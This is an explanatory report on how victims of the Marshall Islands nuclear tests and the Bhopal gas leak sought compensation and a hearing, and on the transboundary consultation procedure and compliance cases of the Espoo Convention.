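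Congress revived the 1990 compensation law in July 2025 on more generous terms. All three groups of claimants now receive $100,000, and downwinders generally need only one year's residence, down from two. The affected area now includes all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, as well as parts of Nevada and Arizona. New Mexicans had waited longest, since the United States exploded the first atomic bomb there in 1945 and the original law did not cover the people living nearby. The new law also covers some people who lived near waste from the bomb programme in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply.

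Many exposed people still don't qualify for compensation, including residents of Colorado and Montana, people whose cancer is not on the list, and the people of Guam. Scientists advising Congress concluded in 2005 that Guam had received measurable fallout from the Pacific tests. Its residents are American citizens, but their delegate in Congress can't vote on final passage of a bill.

The Act still excludes Marshallese claims that fall under the 1986 settlement. A Marshallese woman who was on Rongelap during a test at Bikini and later developed a listed cancer therefore cannot claim the $100,000 available to an American serviceman who took part in that test and developed the same cancer.

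For a sick person, the two schemes were not very different on paper, although the Tribunal's highest payments were more than double what a downwinder could get before 2025. The Tribunal also compensated communities for their land, which the American law does not. The schemes differed mainly in what happened when the money ran out. The American scheme ran short in 2000, and the Justice Department sent approved claimants letters promising to pay them later. Congress provided the money the next year and then made the payments automatic. When the Tribunal ran short, the Marshallese could only petition Congress.

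Having voting members of Congress almost certainly helped the downwinders. Senators from Utah pushed for the 1990 law, and a senator from Missouri led the campaign to renew and widen it. But a vote was not enough, as Colorado and Montana show. The downwinders' claims were also easier to fund than the Tribunal's awards. The American scheme paid out slightly more in total, but it did so through tens of thousands of modest payments over 34 years, so Congress never faced a single large cost like that of restoring an atoll.

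### Investigators from the United Nations

The Marshallese also took their case back to the United Nations. In 2012 Calin Georgescu, an independent expert on hazardous waste appointed by the Human Rights Council, visited the Marshall Islands and the United States. He urged the United States to fund the Tribunal's awards in full and to release more information. The American delegation objected to parts of his report, and the awards stayed unpaid.

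OHCHR's longer inquiry of 2024 drew on three visits to the islands. Its staff met ministers, chiefs, survivors and members of the National Nuclear Commission, the government body that handles the legacy of the tests. They also consulted the American embassy and the Department of Energy, and collected written submissions and oral tradition, which the Marshallese call *bwebwenato*. These methods are good for learning how people have lived with the tests and what they want, but less useful for establishing what caused an illness, because nobody cross-examined the witnesses or compared exposed and unexposed groups.

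According to UN Geneva (2024), OHCHR's deputy head told the Council that the people it consulted raised missing information more often than any other issue. The United States reports that it has declassified more than 10 million pages, including records on human radiation experiments and weapons testing. But an official American study from 2022 estimated that at least 40 million more pages, and perhaps over 80 million, still needed review. Some of the released documents are heavily redacted. The same study estimated that declassifying more records on the 67 tests would cost $100 million to $200 million. The new Compact's $10 million for documents would cover at most a tenth of that, even if the islanders could spend it on new releases.

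The gaps affect basic questions, such as why Bravo's fallout reached people. The American government has blamed an unexpectedly large explosion and a sudden change in the wind. But according to a history published by a US defence agency in 2013, the size was "not a total surprise" and the wind shift made no significant difference to the fallout on Rongelap and Utirik. The usual explanation of the accident therefore needs more support than the public record gives it, though this doesn't mean that officials exposed the islanders on purpose, which is the most serious accusation about Project 4.1.

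OHCHR also found that nobody had fully surveyed the country for radiation. A nationwide study finished in 1995 reportedly gave detailed analysis for only 432 of about 1,200 islands. The Marshall Islands lacks the staff and equipment to do this work itself, so it depends on American measurements, including those for Runit, an island of Enewetak. The American military buried radioactive waste in a bomb crater there and covered it with concrete in 1979. The crater has no lining, and the waste is in contact with groundwater.

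Tahiti Infos (2026) reports that Bernard Duhaime, another UN expert, called the Runit dome a nuclear time bomb. The Department of Energy considers leaks a minor concern because the lagoon already contains far more radioactive material than the dome does. That argument is plausible, but it is not very reassuring to people who fish in the lagoon. The Marshallese would find it easier to accept if scientists they had chosen could check it.

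The 2024 report recommended that the United States consider a formal apology, release its records as fully as possible, and consider funding full reparation. Hilda Heine, the Marshallese president, told the Council that September that her people had waited almost 80 years without an official apology, according to the Pacific Islands News Association (PINA). Congress had apologised to American downwinders in the 1990 law.

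### The 2026 report and the Trusteeship Council

At the UN Human Rights Council's request, OHCHR presented a further report (A/HRC/63/76) on 1 October 2026. This time it asked the United States to recognise that there had not yet been a full and fair settlement, to give all Marshallese full reparation, and to release all its information on the tests. Awa Dabo, OHCHR's deputy head, said that the settlement had left out harm to future generations, moral damage and environmental damage. OHCHR also called for health care as part of the remedy, and for redress based on Marshallese culture and local priorities (PINA, *Marshall Islands nuclear victims still seek justice 80 years after testing began*, 2026).

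OHCHR also made a recommendation that was not in the 2024 report. It asked the international community to consider acknowledging and apologising for the tests' effects through the Trusteeship Council, whose 1954 resolution had let testing continue. Unlike an American apology, this would cover the United Nations' part in the testing.

The Trusteeship Council suspended its work in 1994, when the last trust territory became independent, but it still exists. Its members are now the five permanent members of the Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. Unlike the Security Council, it decides by simple majority, so the United States could not veto an apology. But Britain and France might well resist one, because they helped write the 1954 resolution and later tested their own bombs in the Pacific.

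PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026) reports that the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution without a vote on 7 October. Samoa had introduced it for eight Pacific countries. The American seat was empty during the debate because the United States had withdrawn from the Council the year before. The resolution asks OHCHR to keep giving the Marshall Islands technical help with the human rights, health and environmental damage from the tests. That help could pay for archivists or training, but the resolution does not oblige the United States to compensate anyone.

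The islanders can now get a far more sympathetic hearing at the United Nations than they did when they petitioned it in 1954, but they have less hope of a reply from the United States. It had to send a delegate to answer them in 1954, because it was responsible for the islands and sat on the council that supervised its administration of them, whereas in 2026 it could stay away.

### Illness and land outside the claims

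Claims records are good evidence of what a legal system recognised, but a much less reliable count of who fell ill because of the tests. The Tribunal made illness awards to about 2,000 people. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout would cause about 170 cancers over the lifetimes of some 25,000 Marshallese alive during or soon after the tests, or 1.6 per cent of all the cancers expected among them. For the 82 people who were on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae during the Bravo test, they attributed more than half of the cancers to fallout.

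The two figures are compatible. The Tribunal also paid for conditions other than cancer, and it gave every claimant the benefit of the doubt, so some of its awards went to people who would have fallen ill anyway. That was fair, because a stricter rule would have turned away people whom fallout had harmed. The $2.6 billion in American payments likewise doesn't measure how many downwinders the tests made ill.

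Other illnesses never became compensation claims. The Marshall Islands has no pathologist or oncologist, according to OHCHR, so some people have probably died of undiagnosed cancers. Women have described miscarriages and babies born without bones. OHCHR reports these accounts but does not give a count, and it notes that scientists have not yet detected inherited effects of radiation in humans. It also describes people who replaced local food with processed food because they feared contamination, which may have contributed to the country's high rates of diabetes. Someone with diabetes would find it very hard to prove that link to a tribunal, even if it exists.

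The loss of land was even harder to value in a claim. The Tribunal could estimate the rent on Bikini, but rent is a poor measure of what the land meant to owners who didn't want to let it. Most of the community ended up on Kili, which is less than half the size of Bikini and has no lagoon to fish in. Displaced people from Bikini and Rongelap live on land that belongs to others, and some are reluctant to plant crops there. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the human rights of internally displaced persons* (Gaviria Betancur, 2025) examined their situation together with displacement from disasters and climate change, since rising seas now also threaten the islands people moved to. OHCHR reports that some families bury their dead above ground because they still hope to take them home.

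## Bhopal in the court record

In 1989 India's government settled the claims of all the victims of the Bhopal gas leak for a fixed sum. The money arrived in full and on time, whereas most of the Marshallese awards are still unpaid. But the victims had no part in agreeing the amount, and some of them spent the next three decades asking courts to hear them about it. Much of the detailed evidence on the disaster comes from those lawsuits.

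### Warnings before the leak

The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, an Indian company 50.9 per cent owned by the American firm Union Carbide Corporation. It opened in 1969 and at first only mixed pesticides from ready-made ingredients. One ingredient, methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that evaporates easily, came from the United States in steel containers. In 1975 Union Carbide decided to make the ingredients at Bhopal. Zoning rules barred polluting industry within two kilometres of the railway station, but the company persuaded the authorities to let it go ahead, according to Muralidhar (2004), in *Unsettling Truths, Untold Tales*, a legal history written with the help of victims' groups.

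It is less clear who first chose the site and the products. Keenan (1986), the American judge who decided where the victims could sue, left this open in *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster*, though he noted that the subsidiary made its pesticides at the Indian government's request and with its approval. *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (French Ministry for Sustainable Development, 2014) points out that making MIC on site had the advantage of avoiding transport by lorry or rail. But on-site production also meant keeping large tanks of MIC next to a crowded city. A company manual quoted on the campaign page *The Crime of Union Carbide 02* warned that MIC was more likely to become contaminated in bulk storage than in sealed drums, and that the possible loss was much greater.

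Accidents began soon after the MIC unit opened. In December 1981 a leak of phosgene, another toxic gas, killed a worker, and early in 1982 a second leak put 25 workers in hospital. That May three of Union Carbide's American employees inspected the plant and found 61 hazards, 30 of them major, including 11 in the units that handled phosgene and MIC. In September the subsidiary disconnected the plant's alarm from its public siren so that minor leaks would not cause "undue panic" in the neighbourhood. In October another leak put hundreds of nearby residents in hospital.

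Some people in Bhopal tried to raise the alarm. The journalist Rajkumar Keswani wrote a series of articles about the plant in the local press in 1982. In March 1983 a lawyer, Shahnawaz Khan, served a legal notice on the subsidiary, stating that the plant seriously endangered its workers and neighbours. The works manager replied in April, less than a year after the American inspectors had listed 61 hazards, that the allegations were baseless.

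The neighbours therefore knew that the plant leaked and that the leaks could hurt them. Nobody seems to have told them what MIC was or what to do if it escaped, such as covering their faces with a wet cloth. When the gas came, many ran into the streets and died there. In the terms used for the other cases, Khan received a reply but not a reasoned one, and the people living around the plant never received notice.

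### How much the parent company controlled

Union Carbide has long argued that the plant was an Indian operation. Its critics say that the American parent designed it, supervised it and knew it was dangerous. Both sides made their cases in sworn statements to Keenan in 1985 and 1986.

Lawyers for the victims and the Indian government said that Union Carbide had supplied the plant's basic design under a 1973 agreement, sent at least nine technicians to India to monitor the work and trained 40 of the plant's staff in West Virginia. Edward Munoz, a former head of the subsidiary, swore that Union Carbide had decided to store methyl isocyanate (MIC) in large quantities despite his warning that only small amounts were safe.

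Union Carbide's witnesses answered that a basic design was only a starting point. Ranjit Dutta, another former manager, said that Indian engineers in Bombay did the detailed design, which took about 80 per cent of the working hours. American design engineers had visited Bhopal only four times in five years. He denied that Munoz had been involved in the storage decision, and said that Munoz was bitter about losing his post and was a paid consultant to one of the victims' lawyers. The company said that the subsidiary had asked for the 1982 inspection and that the plant's managers were responsible for acting on it.

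Keenan thought the company had rebutted the design claims "with notable success". But he was deciding only where most of the evidence was, and expressly declined to say who was liable. Both sides also had reason to exaggerate, because the more the parent had done in America, the stronger the case for a trial there.

Some facts don't depend on these witnesses. The parent held 50.9 per cent of the shares, so it could outvote all the other shareholders. By November 1984, according to Muralidhar, it had decided to dismantle the plant and ship it to Indonesia or Brazil. If it could decide that, it could probably also have insisted on repairs. The parent's experts also understood the danger. Three months before the disaster, they warned of a "real potential" for a catastrophic MIC leak at the sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Carbide Warned Gas Could Leak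 in W. Virginia* (1985).

Indian officials also had considerable power over the plant. Union Carbide's list of the licences its subsidiary had needed filled five pages, and state inspectors had apparently visited about two weeks before the leak. The strongest evidence against the parent company is therefore compatible with the strongest evidence against the Indian authorities.

### The night of 2–3 December 1984

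On the evening of 2 December workers began flushing clogged pipes with water. In Muralidhar's account, the water got past leaking valves into a tank of MIC and started a reaction that produced heat. The heat sped up the reaction until the pressure forced the gas out. More than 40 tons of gas escaped, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), and the wind carried it over the huts beside the plant and into the most crowded parts of the city.

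The plant had several defences against such a reaction. A refrigeration unit should have kept the liquid near 0°C, which would have slowed the reaction and given the workers more time. A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas, and a flare tower should have burned off the rest. According to the company's own report, quoted in *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a page from the same campaign site, the liquid was at 15 to 20°C, the scrubber had been on standby since October and the flare tower was out of service for maintenance.

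Union Carbide agreed that water caused the reaction but disputed how the water got in. Its chairman, Warren Anderson, said at a news conference in March 1985 that it "could have been a deliberate action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. The company also admitted there that the refrigeration, an alarm system and the flare tower had not been working. It later blamed a disgruntled employee. Even if sabotage started the reaction, it would not explain why so much of the equipment that might have contained it was not working.

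Nobody knows exactly how many people died. In May 1986 the Los Angeles Times article *Judge Sets Deadline for Carbide to Pick Site of Bhopal Trial* reported about 1,700 dead and 270,000 injured. The same month Keenan cited estimates of up to 2,100 deaths and more than 200,000 injuries. Muralidhar cites official records of 3,828 deaths on the day itself. By March 2003 officials had made awards on 15,180 death claims and 553,015 injury claims, but in 2022 the Indian government counted only 5,479 deaths. The difference may be due more to classification than to new evidence, since Muralidhar complains that officials arbitrarily moved victims between categories.

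### One claimant for everybody

American lawyers filed the first suit on 7 December 1984, four days after the leak. *Bhopal in the Federal Courts* (Krishnan, 2020) recounts that victims brought 145 cases in all in federal courts across the United States, and that a judicial panel then combined them before Judge Keenan in New York. Keenan wrote that the American lawyers who flew to Bhopal that winter to sign up clients had done little to improve their country's image.

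India's government responded by taking over the claims. The Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster (Processing of Claims) Act, in Indian Kanoon's text (1985), gave it "the exclusive right to, represent, and act in place of" every claimant, inside or outside India. Victims could no longer decide whether to sue, whom to sue or when to settle. This form of *parens patriae* went further than the usual American version, in which a state sues alongside its citizens without necessarily ending their own right to sue.

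In April 1985 India sued Union Carbide in New York. To keep the case there, it had to argue that its own courts were too slow and lacked the procedures for such a complicated dispute. A law professor who supported its case said India had about a tenth as many judges per head as the United States. Union Carbide, which preferred a trial in India, submitted statements from two eminent Indian advocates who praised the Indian courts.

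Keenan agreed with the company. Most of the witnesses and records were in India, hundreds of potential witnesses were beyond the reach of an American subpoena, and Indian agencies had regulated the plant. He expected the Indian courts to make special arrangements to hear the case quickly. He also wrote that keeping it in New York would be "yet another example of imperialism", but this argument was weaker than his practical ones because the Indian government itself had asked for the case to stay there.

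He set three conditions: that Union Carbide accept the authority of the Indian courts, pay any fair judgment they made against it, and disclose evidence under the generous American rules. An appeals court removed the conditions on payment and disclosure in January 1987. It thought American law already made most foreign judgments enforceable, and that making only one side disclose evidence under American rules was unfair, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987).

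Some of the victims' American lawyers provisionally agreed to settle for $350 million. The Indian government objected, and Keenan ruled that nobody could settle without its approval.

### The price of the settlement

India sued again in Bhopal in September 1986, for about $3.3 billion. In December 1987 the district judge ordered Union Carbide to pay 3.5 billion rupees while the case continued, and a higher court cut this to 2.5 billion. Both sides appealed to India's Supreme Court, where only this interim payment was in dispute. The judges pressed the two sides to settle the whole case and on 14 February 1989 ordered Union Carbide to pay $470 million.

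In May 1989, the Supreme Court of India explained how it had set the amount of the Bhopal settlement, in *Union Carbide Corporation vs. Union of India*. Union Carbide had said that its earlier offer of $350 million had grown with interest to $426 million, and that it would go no higher. India's attorney-general had said that anything under $500 million would be unreasonable. Both left the choice to the judges, who picked $470 million because, with interest, it would soon come to nearly $500 million.

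The judges then checked the amount against a rough count of the victims. They assumed 3,000 deaths, 52,000 serious injuries and 150,000 smaller claims, and allowed more for each death than Indian courts usually awarded for road deaths. But by 1986, people in Bhopal had registered more than 487,000 claims. The judges suspected that many of these were baseless or exaggerated, and relied mainly on hospital records and on figures from the government's own lawsuit. They promised to reconsider the amount if their assumptions about the numbers proved "wholly unrelated to the realities".

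The main reason given for settling was urgency. After four years of litigation, thousands of victims were destitute, and a trial would have led to appeals in India and then more litigation in the United States to collect the money. The subsidiary's Indian assets were worth only about 1 billion rupees, while the settlement was roughly 7.5 billion. Under the agreement, the Indian courts would drop all criminal charges.

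### Heard afterwards

Victims' groups protested, and several people challenged the Act itself. According to InforMEA's case summary, *Charan Lal Sahu, Petitioner v. Union of India, Respondent* (1989), one of them was Keswani, the journalist who had warned about the plant in 1982. The challengers argued that Parliament had taken away their rights without hearing them, and that the government was unfit to represent them.

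In December 1989, the Supreme Court of India upheld the Act in *Charan Lal Sahu vs. Union of India*. The judges thought the victims were too poor, sick and inexperienced to fight a multinational company by themselves, so the state could act as a parent protecting their rights. But they read the Act as requiring the government to find out what the victims thought before it settled. The government could have announced the proposed terms in newspapers and on the radio, invited comments and put those comments before the court. It would not have needed to write to each victim or get everyone's consent.

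Nobody had done this. The chief justice acknowledged the mistake but left the settlement in place, because "to do a great right" it is sometimes permissible "to do a little wrong". He thought a fresh hearing would serve no useful purpose. He wrote that the victims had no new facts to challenge the amount, and that they could still make their case when the court reviewed the settlement.

This reasoning is convincing about the delay, which would have hurt people who needed money for food and medicine, but less convincing about the facts. The most important assumption was the number of victims, and people who lived in the affected neighbourhoods could have explained why so many of them had registered claims. They might not have obtained a larger settlement, since Union Carbide had said it would pay no more than $426 million, but they could have asked for a way to reopen the settlement if the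 numbers were wrong.

Venkatachalliah (1991) wrote the main opinion in the October 1991 review, *Union Carbide Corporation v. Union of India*. He held that neither the lack of a prior hearing nor the lack of a reopening clause invalidated the settlement. Cancelling it would have entitled Union Carbide to its money back. The victims' lawyers had asked the court to cancel the settlement but keep the money in India, which shows how little bargaining power they had by then.

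The victims did win two changes. The judges restored the criminal cases because they saw no good reason to leave such a serious disaster uninvestigated. They also held that India's government must make up any shortfall in the fund and buy eight years of health insurance for at least 100,000 people who had been exposed but were not yet ill.

The restored prosecutions achieved little. Police had arrested Anderson when he came to Bhopal after the leak and released him on bail the same day. He never returned for trial and died in 2014. In 2010, a Bhopal court found seven former managers of the subsidiary guilty of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in prison.

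### What each claimant received

In 2010 the Indian government asked the country's Supreme Court for more money from Union Carbide. By then the government had also revised its count of the people the gas had hurt. The court rejected the request in March 2023. Its ruling, *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation*, compares the assumptions of 1989 with the government's later count.

| Type of claim | Cases assumed in 1989 | Cases by October 2022 | Average allowed in 1989 (rupees) |
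|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3,000 | 5,479 | 233,000 |
| Injuries of the utmost severity | 2,000 | 23 | 400,000 |
| Permanent disability | 30,000 | 5,125 | 83,000 |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 34,343 | 50,000 |
| Minor injury | 50,000 | 527,727 | 20,000 |
| Lost property or livestock | 100,000 | 788 | 10,000–15,000 |
| Total | 205,000 | 573,485 | |

Officials paid the money in two rounds, 15.5 billion rupees and then 15.1 billion. The fund had grown because it earned interest and the government held dollars while the rupee lost value. The total of 30.6 billion rupees averages about 53,300 rupees for each of the 573,485 claims, compared with about $820 per claim from the original $470 million.

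The average is higher in rupees than the 35,400 per case the judges had allowed for in 1989, even though there were nearly three times as many claims. But Indian prices had roughly tripled by the second round in the mid-2000s, so the money bought much less. Most people received slightly less than the average. According to Muralidhar, over 90 per cent of claimants got 25,000 rupees in the first round, and the second round doubled that.

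The judges in 2023 pointed out that, leaving aside minor injuries, the 1989 settlement had provided more than enough. They were right about the totals, because there were far fewer permanent disabilities than expected. However, minor injuries account for 92 per cent of the claims. Union Carbide argued that the government had created the problem by widening its own rules, which eventually allowed payments to people who had merely been in the affected area that night. That is a reasonable objection to using the claims as a medical count, but it doesn't show that the 1989 figure of 50,000 was ever realistic.

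The judges also severely criticized the government's conduct. It had never bought the insurance that the court ordered in 1991, a failure they called "gross negligence". It had supported the victims' challenge to the settlement during the first review without bringing its own, then opposed their later attempts to reopen it. In 2004 it had told the court that claimants were getting more than the law entitled them to. The victims' groups joined the government's case in 2010, but the judges refused to let them "ride on the coattails" of a government that had waited 19 years too long.

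### Should one government speak for all the victims?

The first argument for a single representative is that the victims could not bargain with Union Carbide as equals. Most were poor, and many could not read. Union Carbide could afford years of litigation and had an incentive to settle with the weakest claimants first. An American lawyer working for a share of the payment might also have accepted a poor settlement because it was quick.

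One representative can also offer to end the whole dispute, which 500,000 separate claimants cannot do. A company will usually pay more for this because it no longer has to set money aside for later lawsuits. India got $470 million, compared with the $350 million offered to the private lawyers. But Union Carbide calculated that, with interest on the earlier offer, the increase was only $44 million, or about 10 per cent.

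Speed was the weakest of the advantages in practice. The settlement took over four years, and Muralidhar found that no claimant received an award in less than seven years. But separate trials might well have taken even longer, and after Keenan's ruling most would have had to take place in the same crowded Indian courts.

The objections are mainly about conflicts of interest. State-controlled financial institutions owned about 22 per cent of the subsidiary, so critics said the government was suing its own business partner. The Supreme Court replied that India had sued only the American parent, and that necessity would override any remote conflict because nobody else could represent the victims as effectively. The shareholding was probably too small to matter much, since losing their whole share of the subsidiary's assets would have cost the state institutions about 220 million rupees, or 3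 per cent of the settlement.

The petitioners' more serious accusation was that the government was partly to blame because it had allowed the factory to operate without proper safeguards. A full trial would have examined the factory's licences and inspections, and Union Carbide had already suggested that it might bring state and city officials into the case as defendants. A settlement spared the government that embarrassment and the victims a long wait. The judgments contain no evidence that a wish to avoid embarrassment influenced the amount, but the victims had no independent lawyer in the negotiations who could have checked.

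The victims also had no other court to turn to. Some filed new class actions in Texas, claiming that the settlement was inadequate and that the Indian government had a conflict of interest (Quimbee, *Bi v. Union Carbide Chemicals & Plastics Co*). A federal judge dismissed these too, and in 1993 an appeals court upheld the dismissal because India had made itself the victims' only representative.

The Supreme Court's own reading of the Act suggests a better arrangement. The government could have negotiated alone but published the terms before they became final, and an independent lawyer could have presented the victims' objections to the judges. This would have kept most of the advantages of a single settlement, though it would probably have added some months to a process that took years.

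### What no court heard

The civil cases established little about fault, which is a reason to doubt that liability can replace giving exposed people a say. Keenan wrote that the gas had escaped "for reasons not yet determined". The settlement ended the Indian suit before trial, so no civil court tested the sabotage account or decided whether the parent company controlled the plant. Within days of the disaster, Madhya Pradesh had appointed a judge to lead a public inquiry, but it let the inquiry's term expire a year later. There was plenty of documentary evidence, as Indian investigators had seized 78,000 pages from the plant by 1986.

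The court records are reliable on offers, dates and who was allowed to speak, but much less so on causes, where they mostly preserve what witnesses with a stake in the case chose to say under oath. The criminal trial examined negligence by the Indian managers, but neither Anderson nor the parent company stood trial.

Individual victims hardly appear in the judgments. They did have hearings of a kind in the claims courts, which Muralidhar's team asked claimants about in a detailed questionnaire. A typical claimant made more than five visits of two hours each and had no more than ten minutes with the judge. Few people appealed, and 26.5 per cent of those who did had their award reduced. The victims' groups who helped with the research may have steered it towards dissatisfied people, but there is no similar survey from the government's side to compare it with.

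The settlement's categories also left out a second disaster, the contamination from chemical waste that the plant's owners had dumped in and around the site for years. SOCHARA's *Facts Finding Mission on Bhopal* reported that more than 10,000 people nearby, most of them gas victims, were routinely drinking contaminated water. In 1990, while the settlement was still under review, campaigners had published tests that showed at least seven toxic chemicals there. In 2023 the judges ruled that the environmental damage gave the government no reason to ask for more compensation, because everyone could have foreseen it in 1989.

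### Who gained a right to know

The disaster changed the law most quickly in the United States. The plant at Institute was almost identical to the one in Bhopal, and in August 1985 a leak of a different chemical there sent more than 100 people to hospital. In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Companies must now tell state and local emergency planners and the fire service which hazardous chemicals they keep above certain amounts, and must report dangerous releases immediately. Local committees, which include residents, draw up emergency plans. Many factories must also report their yearly releases of certain toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the figures.

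This law would have given people living near the Bhopal plant much of what they lacked: the name of the chemical, an estimate of the quantity and a plan for escaping it. But it applies only to plants in the United States. It did nothing for people living beside an American company's factory abroad, although the disaster that prompted it had happened to people in that position.

The Act also gives people information but no veto. The plant at Institute went on making and storing MIC for another 25 years. Its later owner, Bayer, gave up production in 2011, after neighbours had sued to stop it from restarting. Their lawsuit contributed to that decision, though Bayer had already announced that it would phase out MIC.

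India passed a general environmental law in 1986. The next year it amended its factories law to make operators of hazardous plants disclose the dangers to their workers, the local authority and the public nearby. This gave people like the residents of Bhopal a legal right to be told of the dangers, but it is doubtful how much they were told. In 2004 Muralidhar was still urging lawmakers to make companies spread awareness of such risks among their neighbours, and he thought Indian industry was no safer than it had been in 1984.

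### The waste goes to Pithampur

Four decades after the leak, a new dispute arose over a small part of the abandoned plant's waste, which had been packed and stored under a roof at the site. Officials had spent years looking for somewhere to burn it. A plan to fly it to Germany failed in 2012 after objections there, and an incinerator at Pithampur, an industrial town about 250 kilometres from Bhopal, burned a trial load in 2015. In December 2024 the High Court of Madhya Pradesh ordered the state to remove the waste within four weeks.

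On the night of 1 January 2025 a convoy of 12 lorries took about 337 tonnes of waste from Bhopal to Pithampur. Residents feared that the smoke and ash would poison their air and water, and two days later they shut down the town in protest. Two men set themselves on fire and survived with burns. Officials insisted that the incinerator was safe, but they postponed the burning and asked the court for more time to win people's confidence.

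The protesters won a delay of about eight weeks and a more cautious procedure. India's Supreme Court declined to intervene in late February, and the operators then burned three test loads of ten tonnes each while officials monitored the emissions. The state reported that the emissions stayed within legal limits. The operators burned the rest between May and the end of June.

Pithampur's residents could vote in the state that made the decision, and they could draw on newspapers, courts and the example of Bhopal, but officials made their main effort to explain the plan only after the waste had arrived. Some survivors in Bhopal also opposed the burning. They pointed out that the 337 tonnes were a tiny fraction of the contaminated material, most of which is still in the soil around the old plant, and they wanted Dow Chemical, which now owns Union Carbide, to take the waste back to the United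 States.

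## The Espoo Convention: its procedure and its compliance cases

In Pithampur, officials did most of their explaining after the waste had arrived. The Espoo Convention requires governments to explain hazardous projects across borders while they are still being planned. The treaty came into force in 1997, and by September 2019 it had 45 members, including the European Union, across Europe, North America, the Caucasus and Central Asia, according to UNECE, which provides the treaty's secretariat.

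General international law requires states to assess serious risks to their neighbours, as the Uruguay pulp mill case established, but lets each state decide the details of the assessment. The Espoo Convention adds a fixed series of steps, a role for the foreign public and a committee that examines breaches. The committee's files show how some governments acted when they had a duty to warn people abroad but did not want to.

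### From notification to final decision

The procedure starts when officials in the state of origin check whether a planned project is on the treaty's list and whether it is likely to cause significant harm in another member state. The list in UNECE's current edition has 22 headings, including nuclear power stations, oil refineries, integrated chemical works, large dams, toxic waste incinerators and chicken farms with more than 85,000 broilers. A plant like the one at Bhopal would probably qualify if it stood close enough to a border. The list contains only physical projects, not software. If a project is not on the list, a neighbouring government can ask to discuss it, but the procedure applies only if both sides agree.

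When a listed project is likely to cause significant harm abroad, the state of origin must notify every government it thinks may be affected. It must do this as early as possible, and no later than it tells its own public. The notification describes the project, what is known about its effects across the border, and the kind of decision to be made, and it sets a reasonable deadline for a reply.

The affected state then says whether it wants to take part. If it declines or misses the deadline, most of the later steps no longer apply, including the specific duties to inform its public and pass on their comments. People in a border town may therefore lose their chance to object because a ministry official in their own capital thought the risk was small or failed to reply in time.

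If the affected state takes part, it receives the assessment documents. These must describe the expected damage, ways to limit it, and reasonable alternatives, including not building at all. They must also state the assumptions behind the predictions and what the experts don't know, and include a summary for non-specialists. The two governments share responsibility for getting the documents to people in the areas at risk and for sending those people's comments to the authority that will decide.

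Article 2(6) entitles the foreign public to an opportunity to participate equivalent to that of the public at home. This standard is only relative, so if people at home get 30 days to read 2,000 pages, people abroad can expect much the same. The treaty also doesn't say who must translate the documents, or how much of them, so people abroad may receive them in a language they can't read.

The two governments then consult about alternatives, ways to reduce the harm, and monitoring paid for by the state of origin. Under Article 6, the final decision must take "due account" of the assessment, these consultations and the public's comments. No affected state has a veto, and the treaty doesn't require anyone to choose the safest site.

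Some duties continue after the decision. If important new information about harm abroad emerges before work begins, the governments must share it and, if either asks, discuss whether to revise the decision. Either government can also ask for monitoring once the project is running. If monitoring shows significant harm, they must consult on how to reduce it, but the treaty provides no compensation for the people harmed.

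### Disputes about risk and complaints about breaches

A government has no duty to notify anyone of a project that it judges harmless. An affected state that hears of the project another way can demand information and talks. If the two still disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can take the question to an inquiry commission.

The inquiry commission has three members. Each government appoints a scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president who has no ties to either country. If one government refuses to appoint an expert, UNECE's head can appoint one, so a state can't block an inquiry by staying away. The commission is supposed to report within two months, or four at most. It decides by majority, and only on whether significant harm is likely. If it finds that harm is likely, the state of origin should carry out the Convention's procedure, but it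 may still approve the project afterward.

A different body, the Implementation Committee, handles complaints that a state has broken the treaty. Governments nominate its members, and only a government can make a formal complaint. Campaigners and members of the public can send the Committee information, and it can open its own case if that information gives it a "profound suspicion of non-compliance".

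The Committee holds most of its discussions in private, and members stay out of cases that concern the country that nominated them (UNECE, *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session*, 2023). The Meeting of the Parties, a conference of all the member governments held about every three years, decides whether to endorse the Committee's findings. The treaty calls this process "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented", and neither body can fine a state. A dispute can go to the International Court of Justice or to binding arbitration only if the states involved have accepted that route.

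### Ukraine's Bystroe canal

In 2004 Ukraine began dredging a deep-water shipping route to the Black Sea along the Bystroe branch of the Danube, through a nature reserve near the Romanian border. Romania complained that Ukraine should have notified it first. According to an account published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, Ukraine replied that the treaty did not apply because the work was on Ukrainian territory. That argument was weak because the treaty covers projects in one country that harm another.

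Romania asked for an inquiry commission, the first in the treaty's history. The experts reported in July 2006, long after the treaty's deadline of a few months. All of them, including Ukraine's own expert, found that significant harm was likely, which is strong evidence about the risk. Dredging would destroy floodplain where fish spawned and birds nested, and sediment would harm fish downstream and cloud the Black Sea where the dredgers dumped it.

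Work resumed that November, when a Ukrainian dredger returned to clear stretches that had silted up since 2004, according to *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) by the International Commission for the Protection of the Danube River (ICPDR). Talks had stalled by early 2008, but ICPDR's *Finding a common ground for international cooperation* (2008) describes a turn towards cooperation soon afterwards.

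Romania had also complained to the Implementation Committee, which found Ukraine in breach. In May 2008 the member governments met in Bucharest and agreed to issue a formal caution unless Ukraine stopped work and repealed its approval of the canal's second phase. Ukraine told the meeting that it would repeal the approval and was ready for more consultations, according to UNECE's *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention* (2008).

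The canal's first phase stayed in use. An undated factsheet in the conservation group WWF's *Danube* series reports that Ukraine had finished and was maintaining that phase but had not begun the second, which would have deepened the canal and added a dyke out into the sea. The dispute may have helped delay the second phase, though cost or weak demand could also have played a part.

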